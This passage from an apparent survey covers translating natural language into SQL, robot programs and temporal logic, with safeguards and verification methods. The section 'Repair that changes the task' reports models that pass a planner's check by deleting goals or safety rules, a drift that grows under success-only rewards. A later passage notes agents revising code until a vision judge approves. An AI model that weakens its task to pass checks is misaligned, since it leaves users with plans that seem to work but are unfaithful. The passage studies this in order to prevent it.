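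A question may also have no answer in the database. If someone asks which samples are contaminated and the table has no column for contamination, the right response is to say so. A translator might instead choose the most similar column and write a query that returns every sample with the status "rejected", which could include samples rejected for a torn label. Such a query resembles the planning goals that Balyo and colleagues' models wrote for requests that had no correct translation.

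Ordinary BIRD and Spider scores give little information about this risk, because every question has a reference answer and a refusal counts as a failure. Cleaning a dataset can make it even less informative about the risk. Zhu and Choi's experts checked that each training question was answerable and had a non-empty answer, which is sensible for training but removes the cases in which a system should decline.

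### Protecting the data from a wrong query

No current translator is reliable enough to be the only protection for a company's data. Databases have long had their own access controls, which apply at runtime to every query, whether or not it was translated correctly.

The simplest safeguard is a read-only account. If the translator's account can run SELECT but not change anything, a mistaken DELETE fails with an error. The account should also have access only to the tables and columns that its users may see, because a read-only query can still reveal confidential data such as salaries.

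Row-level permissions go further. Suppose each researcher may see only the samples that they requested, and the translator connects to the database under the researcher's own account. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator could write:

```
GRANT SELECT ON samples TO maria;
ALTER TABLE samples ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_samples ON samples FOR SELECT TO maria
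  USING (requested_by = current_user);
```

PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query that Maria's account runs on the table, so the result contains only her samples even if the generated query omits that restriction. PostgreSQL normally exempts administrators and the table's owner, so the protection is lost if the translator connects as either. It is also weak if all users share one account and the policy reads the user's name from a session setting, because a generated query could change that setting.

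Limits on running time and on the number of returned rows protect the database from mistaken queries that use too many resources, such as one that pairs every row of one large table with every row of another. The program that sends the query should enforce the time limit, because an ordinary PostgreSQL session can change its own time limit.

These controls protect the data but don't ensure that the answer is correct. The shop manager would still get an empty list from the NOT IN query. Permissions can also make the result of a correct query misleading. If Maria asks how many samples the building holds, the database counts only the ones she is allowed to see, so the interface should indicate that the total is partial.

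Some users need to change data, and a read-only account is then too strict. The translator can propose the change and leave the decision to a person. Suppose someone asks it to mark the expired samples in the storeroom as discarded, and it writes:

```
UPDATE samples SET status = 'discarded' WHERE room = 'B-014';
```

If a model translates a request to update expired samples into a query that leaves out "expired", the database will still run it without an error. Before anything changes, the interface can run a SELECT with the same condition as the update and show the rows it would affect. A reviewer who expected three samples and sees forty can stop the update without knowing SQL. The reviewer is less likely to notice four samples instead of three, so a backup or a log of the old values is still necessary.

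## Translating instructions into robot programs

A code policy is a program that a language model writes to control a robot. It sets out the steps to follow, unlike a database query, which describes a result and leaves the steps to the database engine. A reviewer can preview the rows that a query would change, but a robot program takes effect in the world as it runs.

### How a code policy works

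The model receives the instruction and a list of functions that its program may call. For the robot in the research building, the list might be:

```
nearest_person() -> float                    # distance in metres
alarm_is_off() -> bool
robot.pick_up(item: str, room: str)
robot.go_to(place: str)
robot.drive(speed: float, seconds: float)    # speed in metres per second
robot.wait()
robot.stop()
```

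The first two are for perception and the others for movement. The model writes a program that calls these functions, and an interpreter runs it. The program's conditions and loops then determine what happens next. In the running example, a loop keeps the robot in the storeroom by repeating `robot.wait()` until the alarm is off, with no further call to the model. This makes execution fast and takes little compute, but the program can respond only to events that the model wrote code to handle.

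In 2022, Liang and colleagues established the method of having a language model write robot programs, which they called code policies. If a program called a function that did not exist, such as one for the area of an object, the system prompted the model to write that function, and then any missing functions inside it. This raised the best model's score on 37 robotics coding problems from 81% to 95%. They also tested the method on a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls, using instructions and objects that were not in the prompt. Code policies completed 80% of the multi-step tasks. When the same kind of model wrote its plan in plain English instead, it completed 64%, and CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. On tasks that needed exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, code policies scored 62%. The English plans could not be used for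 these tasks because they require arithmetic.

A year later, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) had the model write a reward function, which gives each way of moving a numerical score. For a robot dog told to sit up, the score might rise with the height of its chest. An optimiser then uses a physics simulation to search for the joint movements that score highest. This method handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for code policies. Those policies called ready-made skills such as walking, which are little use when a robot has to stand on its hind legs.

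### High-level and low-level functions

A code policy depends heavily on how much its functions already do. `robot.go_to("lab")` handles the map, the route and the obstacles. With lower-level functions, the program would have to compute a path and set the wheel speeds.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials at each level of difficulty. Average success rose steadily from the hardest level, with low-level functions and no examples of their use, to the easiest, with high-level functions and the exact position of every object.

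Seven of the paper's authors wrote programs with the same functions and averaged 88.5%. No model matched that average when it wrote its program in one pass, but the comparison favors the humans, who ran and debugged their programs before the count began. Most models improved when they could read the program's output and error messages and then write more code. Adding camera images directly to this feedback made results worse, but results improved when a separate vision model described in words what had changed since the last attempt. With that help, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in one pass with high-level ones.

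Fu and colleagues then built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that combines this feedback with several candidate programs per turn and a library of nine helper functions. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, using only low-level functions. The helper functions came from successful programs for the same seven tasks, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

High-level functions help weaker models because they leave fewer things to get wrong. A model that cannot calculate a grasp angle can still call `pick_up`. But each function also contains its designer's assumptions, which a stronger model cannot work around. For example, `robot.go_to("lab")` determines the route, so a program that can only call `go_to` cannot make the robot avoid the corridor, even if the model interpreted the rule correctly. Fu and colleagues found that models with low-level functions sometimes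 wrote a fallback method for locating an object, which the fixed high-level functions did not allow.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the pick-and-place function at first rejected every point on a shirt because it classified the shirt as a large rigid object. No agent, however capable, could have folded clothes with it. Before the tests, a coding agent revised the function seven times with guidance from one of the researchers.

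### Deciding between movements

A program written in advance contains all its decisions before the robot moves. In URAI, a system by Ge and colleagues, the model makes some of those decisions while the robot is working. Each function, which they call a tool, carries out a complete movement, such as picking up a block and placing it elsewhere. The model looks at the result before choosing the next tool.

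Four models attempted five simulated tasks: pouring a liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks. Each model had five attempts per task. With URAI, the models succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 18% when they chose every position of the robot's fingertips themselves. Two of the models also wrote complete programs in advance, using the same tools as URAI.

| Who decides the next movement | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Both models |
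|---|---|---|---|
| The model, one fingertip position at a time | 16% in 13.8 minutes | 32% in 17.4 minutes | 12 of 50 |
| A program written in advance | 24% in 7.0 minutes | 24% in 15.1 minutes | 12 of 50 |
| The model, after each tool has finished | 52% in 9.4 minutes | 60% in 13.4 minutes | 28 of 50 |

The model could inspect the scene, measure depths and do dry runs before writing the program, and the program could branch on values the tools returned. The programs still succeeded no more often than fingertip control. Much of URAI's lead came from block swapping, but without that task URAI still succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts, compared with 11 for the programs. A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so the tools were good enough for most of the work. The models' choices were weaker than the tools, especially the choice of where to pinch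 a sleeve.

On real robots, *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports much better results for programs that run without a model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one program for each of eight jobs, including removing a bottle cap, packing shoes and plugging in a charger. Each program then ran unchanged 30 times on a pair of robot arms. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), with success rates ranging from 83.3% for packing bread to 100% for plugging in the charger.

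The main difference from Ge and colleagues' test is probably that the *ACE-CaP-0* programs had been refined through hours of trials on the robot. The model revised them after failed attempts, with a person resetting the scene for up to ten rounds, and it could request a demonstration in which someone guided the arms by hand. Each program also did only one job. A strong model's first draft may therefore be unreliable even if a tested version works well. The evidence that tested versions work well is also limited, since a program that succeeds in 30 out of 30 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%.

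A program's speed is a reason to prefer it, even if the model makes better decisions when it can think between movements. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eight agents choose how to control simulated robots on a set of hard tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6% of 456 tests in which, by default, the simulation paused while the agent was thinking. On 54 tasks run both with and without these pauses, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17 without them, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 10 to 4. The agents mostly controlled the robot directly when the simulation paused and wrote programs when it did not. In a simulated soccer task, only agents that trained a neural network to control the robot won.

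### Programs that choose the wrong object

A robot can carry out a movement correctly but use the wrong object. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 14 simulated household tasks whose instructions identify an object or a place by position, distance or size, such as "reach the second tool from the left". Each model developed a program over ten practice runs per task. The researchers then froze the programs and tested them on 469 new scenes. For comparison, they used demonstrations of the same tasks to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

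| Controller | Task completed | Wrong object or place |
|---|---|---|
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Program by GPT-6 | 47.3% | 23.0% |
| Program by Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Vision-language-action model, no program | 27.9% | 38.2% |

The three larger models' programs did better than the trained network on both measures. Robots running the two small Qwen models' programs seldom chose the wrong object, but only because 83% to 87% of their runs ended without a decision.

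Fu and colleagues saw a similar advantage for code when the instruction changed. In familiar scenes, they asked for a different object than in the original task, such as the frying pan instead of the moka pot. The best of the trained networks succeeded in at most 1% of these trials on average, and CaP-Agent0 in 14% to 18%. Neither is reliable, but the network seems to have learned to respond more to the scene than to the instruction.

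Still, even the best programs in Chen and colleagues' test sent the arm to the wrong object or place in almost a quarter of the runs. The mistake can be in the program, for example if it counts the tools from the right instead of the left, or in the vision model that the program calls to find them. In both cases, the movement function receives the coordinates of a real object and sends the arm there, so the interpreter does not report an error.

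### Two metres without a check

Timing can also make a program unsafe when every line of it runs correctly. Suppose the robot has to cross an open hall and stay at least a metre away from people. The model writes:

```
if nearest_person() > 1.0:
    robot.drive(speed=0.5, seconds=4)
```

The program reads the sensor once and then drives for four seconds at half a metre per second, so the robot travels two metres without checking again. If someone is standing 1.5 metres ahead, the condition is true and the robot sets off. It comes within a metre of the person after one second and reaches them after three. The robot could also hit someone who steps into the hall after the check.

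The interpreter reports no error. The condition was true when the program tested it, and `drive` worked as intended. But the user wanted the condition to hold throughout the movement. In temporal logic, the user's rule is G ¬person_near, while the program tested ¬person_near only once.

A better version checks between short movements:

```
for _ in range(40):
    if nearest_person() <= 1.0:
        robot.stop()
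        break
    robot.drive(speed=0.5, seconds=0.1)
```

The robot now travels five centimetres between readings. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second comes 20 centimetres closer in that time, and the robot needs some distance to stop, so the limit should be more than a metre. The `break` is also a weak point because it ends the loop but not the program. If the next line is `robot.go_to("lab")`, the robot sets off again immediately. Checking the distance inside `drive` itself, or in a separate runtime check, would be safer because it would then apply to every program, including those whose author didn't account for people.

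The same problem can arise with well-designed tools. URAI checks the whole path of an arm for collisions and impossible joint positions before the arm moves. In the simulated tasks, the arm's movements lasted between 29 and 72 seconds on average, depending on the model. The check cannot detect a hand that reaches into the path during that time.

### What an interpreter can check

Python rejects a program with a missing bracket before the robot moves, but other errors appear only when the interpreter reaches the faulty line. If the last line calls `robot.put_down()`, which is not on the list of functions, the program stops there, with the robot in the lab and the sample still in its gripper. There is no equivalent of a database rollback to undo the steps the robot has already completed.

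A type checker can catch some errors before a program runs. It rejects `robot.drive("fast", 4)` because the speed must be a number, but it accepts `robot.drive(4, 0.5)`, in which the model has swapped the speed and the time. The robot then travels the intended two metres at eight times the intended speed. Separate types for speeds and durations would let the checker catch this error.

Restricting which functions the program can call is a stronger safeguard. If the list has no function for unlocking doors, and the program cannot reach any other code, the robot will not unlock a door however badly the model mistranslates the instruction. A function can also enforce a limit, such as a maximum speed. But the restriction applies to each call separately, so a sequence of permitted calls can still cause harm. The robot drives into the corridor, for example, with the same function it uses to drive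 anywhere else.

A program is also easier to inspect and test than a model that issues each movement directly. An engineer can read the program and notice, for example, that it checks for people only once. Engineers can also run the same program in many test scenes, and the results still apply later as long as the program and the functions it calls have not changed.

An interpreter, however, has no model of the world. In PDDL, the `move` action has preconditions and effects, so a planner can work out where the robot will be after each step before it moves. A Python function usually has only a name and a list of arguments. Nothing in `robot.go_to("lab")` specifies that the robot will pass through the corridor, so the interpreter cannot establish in advance that the program keeps the rule. A planner can prove that a plan keeps the rule, but the proof holds only as far as the planner's model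 of the world is right. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) calls this gap between code and the physical world the main obstacle to controlling robots with programs, because code consists of discrete symbols while real movement is continuous, partly random and dependent on contact and calibration.

### Static analysis, simulation and behaviour trees

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it, as a type checker does. An analyser can enforce rules written for a particular robot, such as "no single call to `drive` may last longer than 0.2 seconds", and would reject the four-second movement. It is less useful when the program calculates the duration from a camera reading, because the value is not known until the program runs. The analyser then has to reject programs that might be safe or accept some that are not. It is a standard result in computer science that no analyser can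 decide every such question about every program.

Simulation runs the program with a virtual robot. It can reveal the unchecked movement, but only if a test includes a scene that triggers the failure. The program passes if the hall is empty, or if someone is 80 centimetres away, because then the robot stays where it is. It fails when a person stands in the robot's path between one and three metres away, or walks in after the check.

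A simulator can also be wrong about the world. In one part of *ACE-CaP-0*, the researchers developed a charger program in six ways, including these four:

- Ten rounds in simulation, followed by a transfer to the real robot, gave a program that failed in all 30 trials.
- Development on the real robot alone, with demonstrations on request, gave 26 successes.
- The same procedure with all the guidance and demonstrations supplied at the start gave 16.
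- Development on the real robot, with demonstrations on request and simulation whenever the model wanted to test an idea, gave 30.

The program developed in simulation could not grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spots at close range. Each method produced only one program, so the gap between 26 and 30 may be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for a complete failure with a clear cause.

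Skills learned in simulation sometimes transfer to real robots. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write better programs by rewarding it when its programs succeeded in simulation, and its success rate at stacking cubes on a real robot rose from 12% to 76%. During training, the programs received exact object positions instead of simulated images, which may have kept them from depending on unrealistic images.

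Tests on a real robot avoid that problem but need somebody to judge each result. In their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary software usually comes with tests that a programmer can rerun after every change, but robot programs do not. Vision models can judge the outcome from images, but in a test of 13 such judges cited in the survey, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (guessing would score 0.5). A coding agent that keeps revising its program until such a judge approves may end up with a program that only looks successful.

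Behaviour trees address the timing problem more directly. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, include them among the forms in which language models write actions. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, and a control program goes through the tree many times a second. Each action reports that it has succeeded, failed or is still running. For the open hall, one branch might be:

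```
ReactiveSequence
    Condition: nobody within 1 metre
    Action:    drive towards the lab
```

The control program retests the condition on every pass before it lets the action continue. If someone comes too close, the condition fails and the robot stops driving, without an explicit loop. The model can still choose the wrong kind of branch. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used library, a plain `Sequence` does not retest a condition that has already succeeded while a later action is running. A tree that uses `Sequence` instead of `ReactiveSequence` is equally valid, but the robot would again drive the whole distance after a single check. The action must also be interruptible. If it calls the original `drive` function and waits four seconds for it to finish, the control program cannot retest the condition until the robot has travelled two metres.

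## Checking a translation before it is used

Engineers can run a robot program in simulation before they use it. A formula or a planning file needs other checks, which differ mainly in the errors they can catch. A parser runs almost instantly but finds only syntax errors. Asking the user takes longer but can expose a misreading that every automatic check missed. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first and ask the user only about any remaining doubts.

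### Grammar and contradictions

A parser rejects a formula if a bracket or an operator is out of place. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) return the parser's error report to the model when parsing fails, and the model tries again. They tested four small open models on 70 requirements. The comparison below shows the effect of this loop when the prompt contains the grammar and a decoder already blocks most ungrammatical tokens.

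| Model | Valid formulas, without → with the loop | Correct formulas, without → with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% → 98.5% | 50.0% → 52.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.7% → 85.7% | 27.1% → 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.7% → 42.8% | 5.7% → 7.1% |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 55.7% → 65.7% | 15.7% → 13.0% |

For Mistral-7B, the loop produced 19 more valid formulas but only one more correct one. Solved examples that resembled the requirement helped much more. Without the loop, they raised Phi-3-mini's share of correct formulas from 15.7% to 60.0%.

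Larger models seldom make the syntax errors that a parser catches. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from software documents five times each. About a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong, but only two had incorrect syntax, apart from small differences in notation. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas) and defining a proposition badly (29).

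A satisfiability checker looks for a sequence of states that satisfies all the formulas at once. If there is none, the formulas contradict each other, and the checker returns a small group of them that conflict. Andresel and colleagues tried this on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Their system translated them as:

```
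G (request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request
```

The checker found the contradiction, which depends on all three requirements because a run without any requests satisfies the first two. When the researchers changed the second requirement to "no request shall be granted", the translator wrote G ¬request. The result was again contradictory, but the contradiction revealed a translation error. With the wording "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A run could then satisfy the combined formula, so the checker missed the real contradiction. This small test shows that the check can find both contradictory requirements and translation errors, but not how often it does.

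In the running command, a satisfiability check finds nothing wrong if the translator swaps the lab and the corridor, since a robot could carry out that command too. It also accepts a permanent ban on the corridor, G ¬in_corridor, because the logic alone doesn't prevent the robot from jumping straight from the storeroom to the lab. The checker can find this contradiction only if it also has the floor plan:

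```
¬in_lab ∧ G (X in_lab → (in_lab ∨ in_corridor))
```

This line means that the robot starts outside the lab and can be in the lab at the next moment only if it is in the lab or the corridor now. Running the checker on the negation of each formula is also worthwhile, because if nothing satisfies the negation, the formula is true of every run and rules out no behavior. Saha and colleagues found that some reference answers in older benchmarks are always true or always false.

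### Comparing several translations

A translator can also write several formulas for one command and check whether they agree. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, call their version equivalence voting:

1. A language model explains and paraphrases the command in 20 different ways.
2. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, which makes 200.
3. A program called Spot sorts the formulas into groups that are logically equivalent.
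4. The system uses a formula from the largest group.

Two formulas are equivalent if the same sequences of states satisfy both. Paraphrasing and voting together raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.6% and from 91.0% to 96.0% on two older datasets. On two new sets with up to five constraints per task, one for a drone and one for a robot arm, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 98.0% and from 87.4% to 95.2%. Wu and colleagues don't separate the effect of the vote from that of the paraphrases. A paraphrase can also change an instruction's meaning. In their example, "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B" became an instruction to visit A and then B, but the vote discarded the resulting formula.

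Grouping by equivalence is important because a good model may write the same rule in many ways. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, at 83% for a single attempt, but only 37% of its pairs of formulas for the same requirement had the same form. Some of the others were equivalent, and a vote on the exact text would have counted them as different answers. The formulas must use the same propositions, though, because Spot treats `alarm_off` and `siren_silent` as different even when they refer to the same thing.

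Wu and colleagues argue that a model with an accuracy above 50% becomes highly reliable after a majority vote among its samples. This is true if its errors are independent. If each sample is right 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent samples is right about 92% of the time. But samples from one model can share a misreading, and then adding more samples only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

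One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 5 of the 30 formulas were correct, and four of the six models never got it right in five attempts. A typical wrong formula, from GPT-5 mini, was:

```
G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)
```

Here *a* means someone has selected the automatic mode, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means the system permits the override. The formula requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it when either does, so a system that always permits the override satisfies the formula. This mistake was common across models, so a vote among several models might not remove it either.

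Saha and colleagues use disagreements among candidate translations to guide repairs instead of taking a vote. Their system finds sequences that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse, and judges each sequence against the original text. The models that wrote the candidates then revise them. On benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, the system scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher than AdaRule, the best earlier method. It also met a necessary condition for correctness on 89 of 106 sections of Virginia's driving laws. Like voting, the method misses errors that all the candidates share, because it relies on disagreements.

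### Translating back into English

Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare the result with the original command. The model that writes the English should see only the formula, since a model that has seen the command can just repeat the command.

Even so, this step can hide the original error, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *FormalRx* about translations of mathematics for the Lean proof checker. In temporal logic, for example, the strong and the weak until would both naturally come back as "stay out of the corridor until the alarm is off". That matches the command word for word, so the user approves it without learning that the command had two possible readings. A language model may also replace the meaning of an odd formula with a more likely one. It could render ¬G red ("not always in the red room") as "avoid the red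 room", because that is what people usually want from robots.

A fixed program is safer for this job. Wu and colleagues used one to produce training data. It goes through a formula's structure and writes stiff but literal English. In that style, the strong until might read, "At some moment the alarm is off, and at every moment before that the robot is not in the corridor." A careful reader can see that the alarm has to stop and that it doesn't matter if it starts again. Neither method can reveal a grounding error. If someone has linked `alarm_off` to the panel's mute button, the English will still read "the alarm is off".

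Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain how the parts of its formula matched the requirement. They found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas, but they doubt that an explanation alone is enough for a developer who doesn't know temporal logic. They recommend also using ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. Their experiment scored the formulas, not how well readers understood them, so it didn't measure how much either aid helps. Because the same model writes the formula and the explanation, the explanation may be just as fluent when the model has misinterpreted the requirement, or may describe something other than what the formula means.

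### Choosing between examples

A user who can't read a formula can usually judge a short description of what the robot does. If two candidate formulas differ in meaning, some sequence of states, called a distinguishing sequence, satisfies one and violates the other. To find one, a program builds a state machine that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the first formula and another that accepts exactly those violating the second. It then searches for the shortest sequence that both accept.

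The corridor clause has four candidates: the strong until, the weak until, the "whenever" rule and the rule about entering. The following sequence, which leaves out the sample, separates the two until formulas from the other two:

```
0  storeroom, alarm ringing       { }
1  storeroom, alarm stops         { alarm_off }
2  storeroom, alarm rings again   { }
3  corridor, alarm ringing        { in_corridor }
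4  lab, and stays there           { in_lab }
```

Both until formulas hold, since they stop restricting the robot at moment 1. The other two fail at moment 3. The next sequence separates those two:

```
0  storeroom, alarm ringing           { }
1  storeroom, alarm stops             { alarm_off }
2  corridor                           { alarm_off, in_corridor }
3  corridor, alarm rings again        { in_corridor }
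4  lab, and stays there               { in_lab }
```

The "whenever" rule fails at moment 3, but the rule about entering holds because the alarm was off when the robot went in. In a third sequence, the alarm never stops and the robot waits in the storeroom forever, which violates only the strong until.

The interface can turn these sequences into ordinary questions:

- "The alarm stops and then starts again. The robot now drives into the corridor. Is that allowed?"
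- If not: "The alarm starts while the robot is already in the corridor, and the robot continues to the lab. Is that allowed?" A yes selects the rule about entering, and a no selects the "whenever" rule.
- If so: "The alarm never stops, so the robot waits outside the corridor forever. Has it broken the rule about the corridor?" A yes selects the strong until, and a no selects the weak one.

Two answers are enough to choose among the four formulas, and the user does not have to read any of them. The search should take the floor plan into account, or it may produce a story in which the robot passes through a wall. If two formulas agree on every sequence that is possible in the building, the difference between them has no effect there, and there is no need to ask the user about it.

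These questions can't uncover an error that all the candidates share, such as swapping the lab and the corridor. The interface should therefore also show a complete run that satisfies the chosen formula. A user who sees the robot finish in the corridor instead of the lab will probably notice the mistake.

nl2spec, a tool that Cosler and others published in 2023, gives the user more control but requires more knowledge. The model lists sub-translations, each of which pairs a phrase of the command with a piece of the formula:

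```
"then go to the lab"                                F in_lab
"stay out of the corridor until the alarm is off"   ¬in_corridor U alarm_off
```

The user can edit, delete or add such pairs, and the model then rewrites the whole formula. Someone who wants the stricter corridor rule changes only the second line. Andresel and colleagues cite the tool's results on 36 difficult sentences, where letting users make corrections raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% with OpenAI's Codex and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. These gains depend on the user recognising a wrong piece of formula. The tool also doesn't indicate which translations need attention, so the user has to review all of them.

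### Asking only when the translator is unsure

In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to ask questions only in doubtful cases while still guaranteeing a chosen success rate. Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it gives GPT-4o the command and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next operator or proposition. It discards invalid answers and merges propositions with similar names, such as "car" and "vehicle". It then uses the share of the remaining answers that name a symbol as a rough measure of the model's confidence in that symbol.

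Such confidence can be misleading, because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times. The researchers therefore calibrate it with 200 commands whose correct formulas they know:

1. For each command, they go through the correct formula and record at every step how often GPT-4o and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the correct next symbol.
2. They keep the lowest of these shares and subtract it from 1. The result is high if either model struggled at any step.
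3. They sort the 200 results. For a target of 95%, they take the 191st smallest, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191.
4. If that value is 0.7, for instance, the system will later keep every symbol that receives at least 1 − 0.7 = 30% of the answers.

The symbols that pass this threshold form a step's candidate set. If GPT-4o's set contains one symbol, the system uses it. If it contains several, DeepSeek-V3 answers the same question, and the system keeps only the symbols in both sets. If more than one is left, the user chooses. If none is left, or none is correct, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

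The guarantee comes from ranking the results. If a new command comes from the same source as the 200 calibration commands, its result is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls within the first 191 is at least 191/201, or 95%. When it does, the correct symbol passes the threshold in both models at every step, so it is among the candidates each time.

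The theorem promises that, for commands drawn at random from that source, the final formula will be equivalent to the intended one with a probability of at least 95%. It depends on these assumptions:

- The calibration commands and the new commands are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The number of samples and the threshold for merging similar names stay the same, as do the models and prompts.
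- The user picks the correct symbol whenever it is among the candidates.
- The calibration formulas express what the users mean.

The 95% guarantee is an average over commands and does not apply to each one. A system could meet it with a rate of 99% on short commands and 80% on long ones, if most commands are short. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 200 commands, the true rate could plausibly be between about 92% and 98%. The remaining 5% can include wrong formulas that the system accepted without asking anyone.

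The last assumption is a problem for ambiguous commands. One command in the dataset tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a street "while delivering" something. The researchers chose one of two readings as correct and note that the guarantee may fail if users prefer the other. The corridor clause could cause the same problem. GPT-4o might start it with ¬ in six of ten answers, leading to an until formula, and with G in the other four, leading to the "whenever" rule. If DeepSeek-V3 starts it with ¬ in nine of ten, only ¬ is in both sets, and the user never learns of the other reading. If the system does ask, the user has to choose between ¬ and G. A question about a distinguishing sequence would be better for someone who knows no logic.

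For each target, the researchers drew 200 calibration commands and 20 test commands, and repeated this ten times. They also tried commands for unfamiliar skills, such as relaying messages or greeting people, without recalibrating.

| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Formulas that needed the user | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
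| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results match the targets within the margin of chance. The second model greatly reduces the number of questions. Without it, 30% to 36.5% of the formulas needed the user's input. In a separate test on 182 commands, translation without the calibrated questions, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer, scored 87.4%. Direct planning with a method called CMAS scored 88%, so this form of translation had no advantage there.

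On unfamiliar tasks, the success rate fell far below the 99% target, but the system hardly asked for more help. It failed on 15.5% of the commands and consulted the user about only 6%. The guarantee no longer applied, and the system's behaviour would not have alerted users to this.

### Repair that changes the task

When a planner finds no plan for the running example because the alarm is on, the right repair is to add the `wait-for-alarm` action. But a model could also clear the planner's error by deleting `(alarm-on)`, removing the restriction on the corridor, or dropping the lab from the goal. Each of these edits makes the problem solvable, and the loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan.

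Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this happens in four planning domains. They counted how many files the planner could solve and how many of those were also faithful to the task. Each method below could call the planner up to six times per task.

| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Share of solved files that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
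| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Repair from planner messages, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Repair from planner messages, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' trained system, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

For Qwen, repair raised the share of tasks solved by 15 points but the share of faithful files by only 10.4. Repair was still useful, but someone who looked only at the planner's results would overestimate the gain in faithful files by almost half.

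Rewarding a model only when the planner succeeded made unfaithful translations more common. The trained model solved 39.8% of the tasks, but it solved only 25.6% of all tasks with a faithful translation. LLM+P with GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 35.5% of the tasks, and 28.3% of all tasks with a faithful translation. More than a third of the trained model's solved files were unfaithful, most often because they weakened the goal.

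Zhang and colleagues' own system trains one model to write files, predict whether the planner will accept them, and repair the failures. It has by far the lowest share of unfaithful files, but it isn't clear why. The predictor learns only from whether the planner accepts a file, the same signal that caused the drift. The paper's evidence about the predictor is also inconsistent. On Blocksworld with scrambled names, what seems to be the same system without the predictor solves no tasks in one table and is faithful on 13% of them in another.

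These experiments used models from 2024, and current ones may drift less. But the risk exists in any loop that stops at the first success. Andresel and colleagues also send contradictions back to the model to resolve, and the easiest way to resolve one is to delete a requirement. A simple protection is to lock the goal and the safety rules during repair. The model may then fix the syntax or add a missing link between rooms, but any edit that removes or weakens a goal or a rule has to go to the user.

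### Estimating a system's error rate

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a system will translate its own users' commands, so its developers need their own test set. It should be a random sample of commands that real users typed, including misspelled and half-finished ones, because the commands a language model generates tend to be more regular.

Two people should write the reference answers independently and discuss every difference. The errors in the SQL benchmarks show how much a single annotator can miss. If the two annotators conclude that a command has two reasonable readings, the test should accept either one, or count asking the user which one was meant as the right response. In one of Andresel and colleagues' tests, the same formulas scored 50.0% when only the expert's reading counted and 63.9% when other plausible readings counted too.

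The set should also keep requests that the formal language can't express, as Balyo and colleagues' set did, with a refusal as the correct answer. The report should list wrong translations separately from unnecessary refusals, because the user notices only the refusals.

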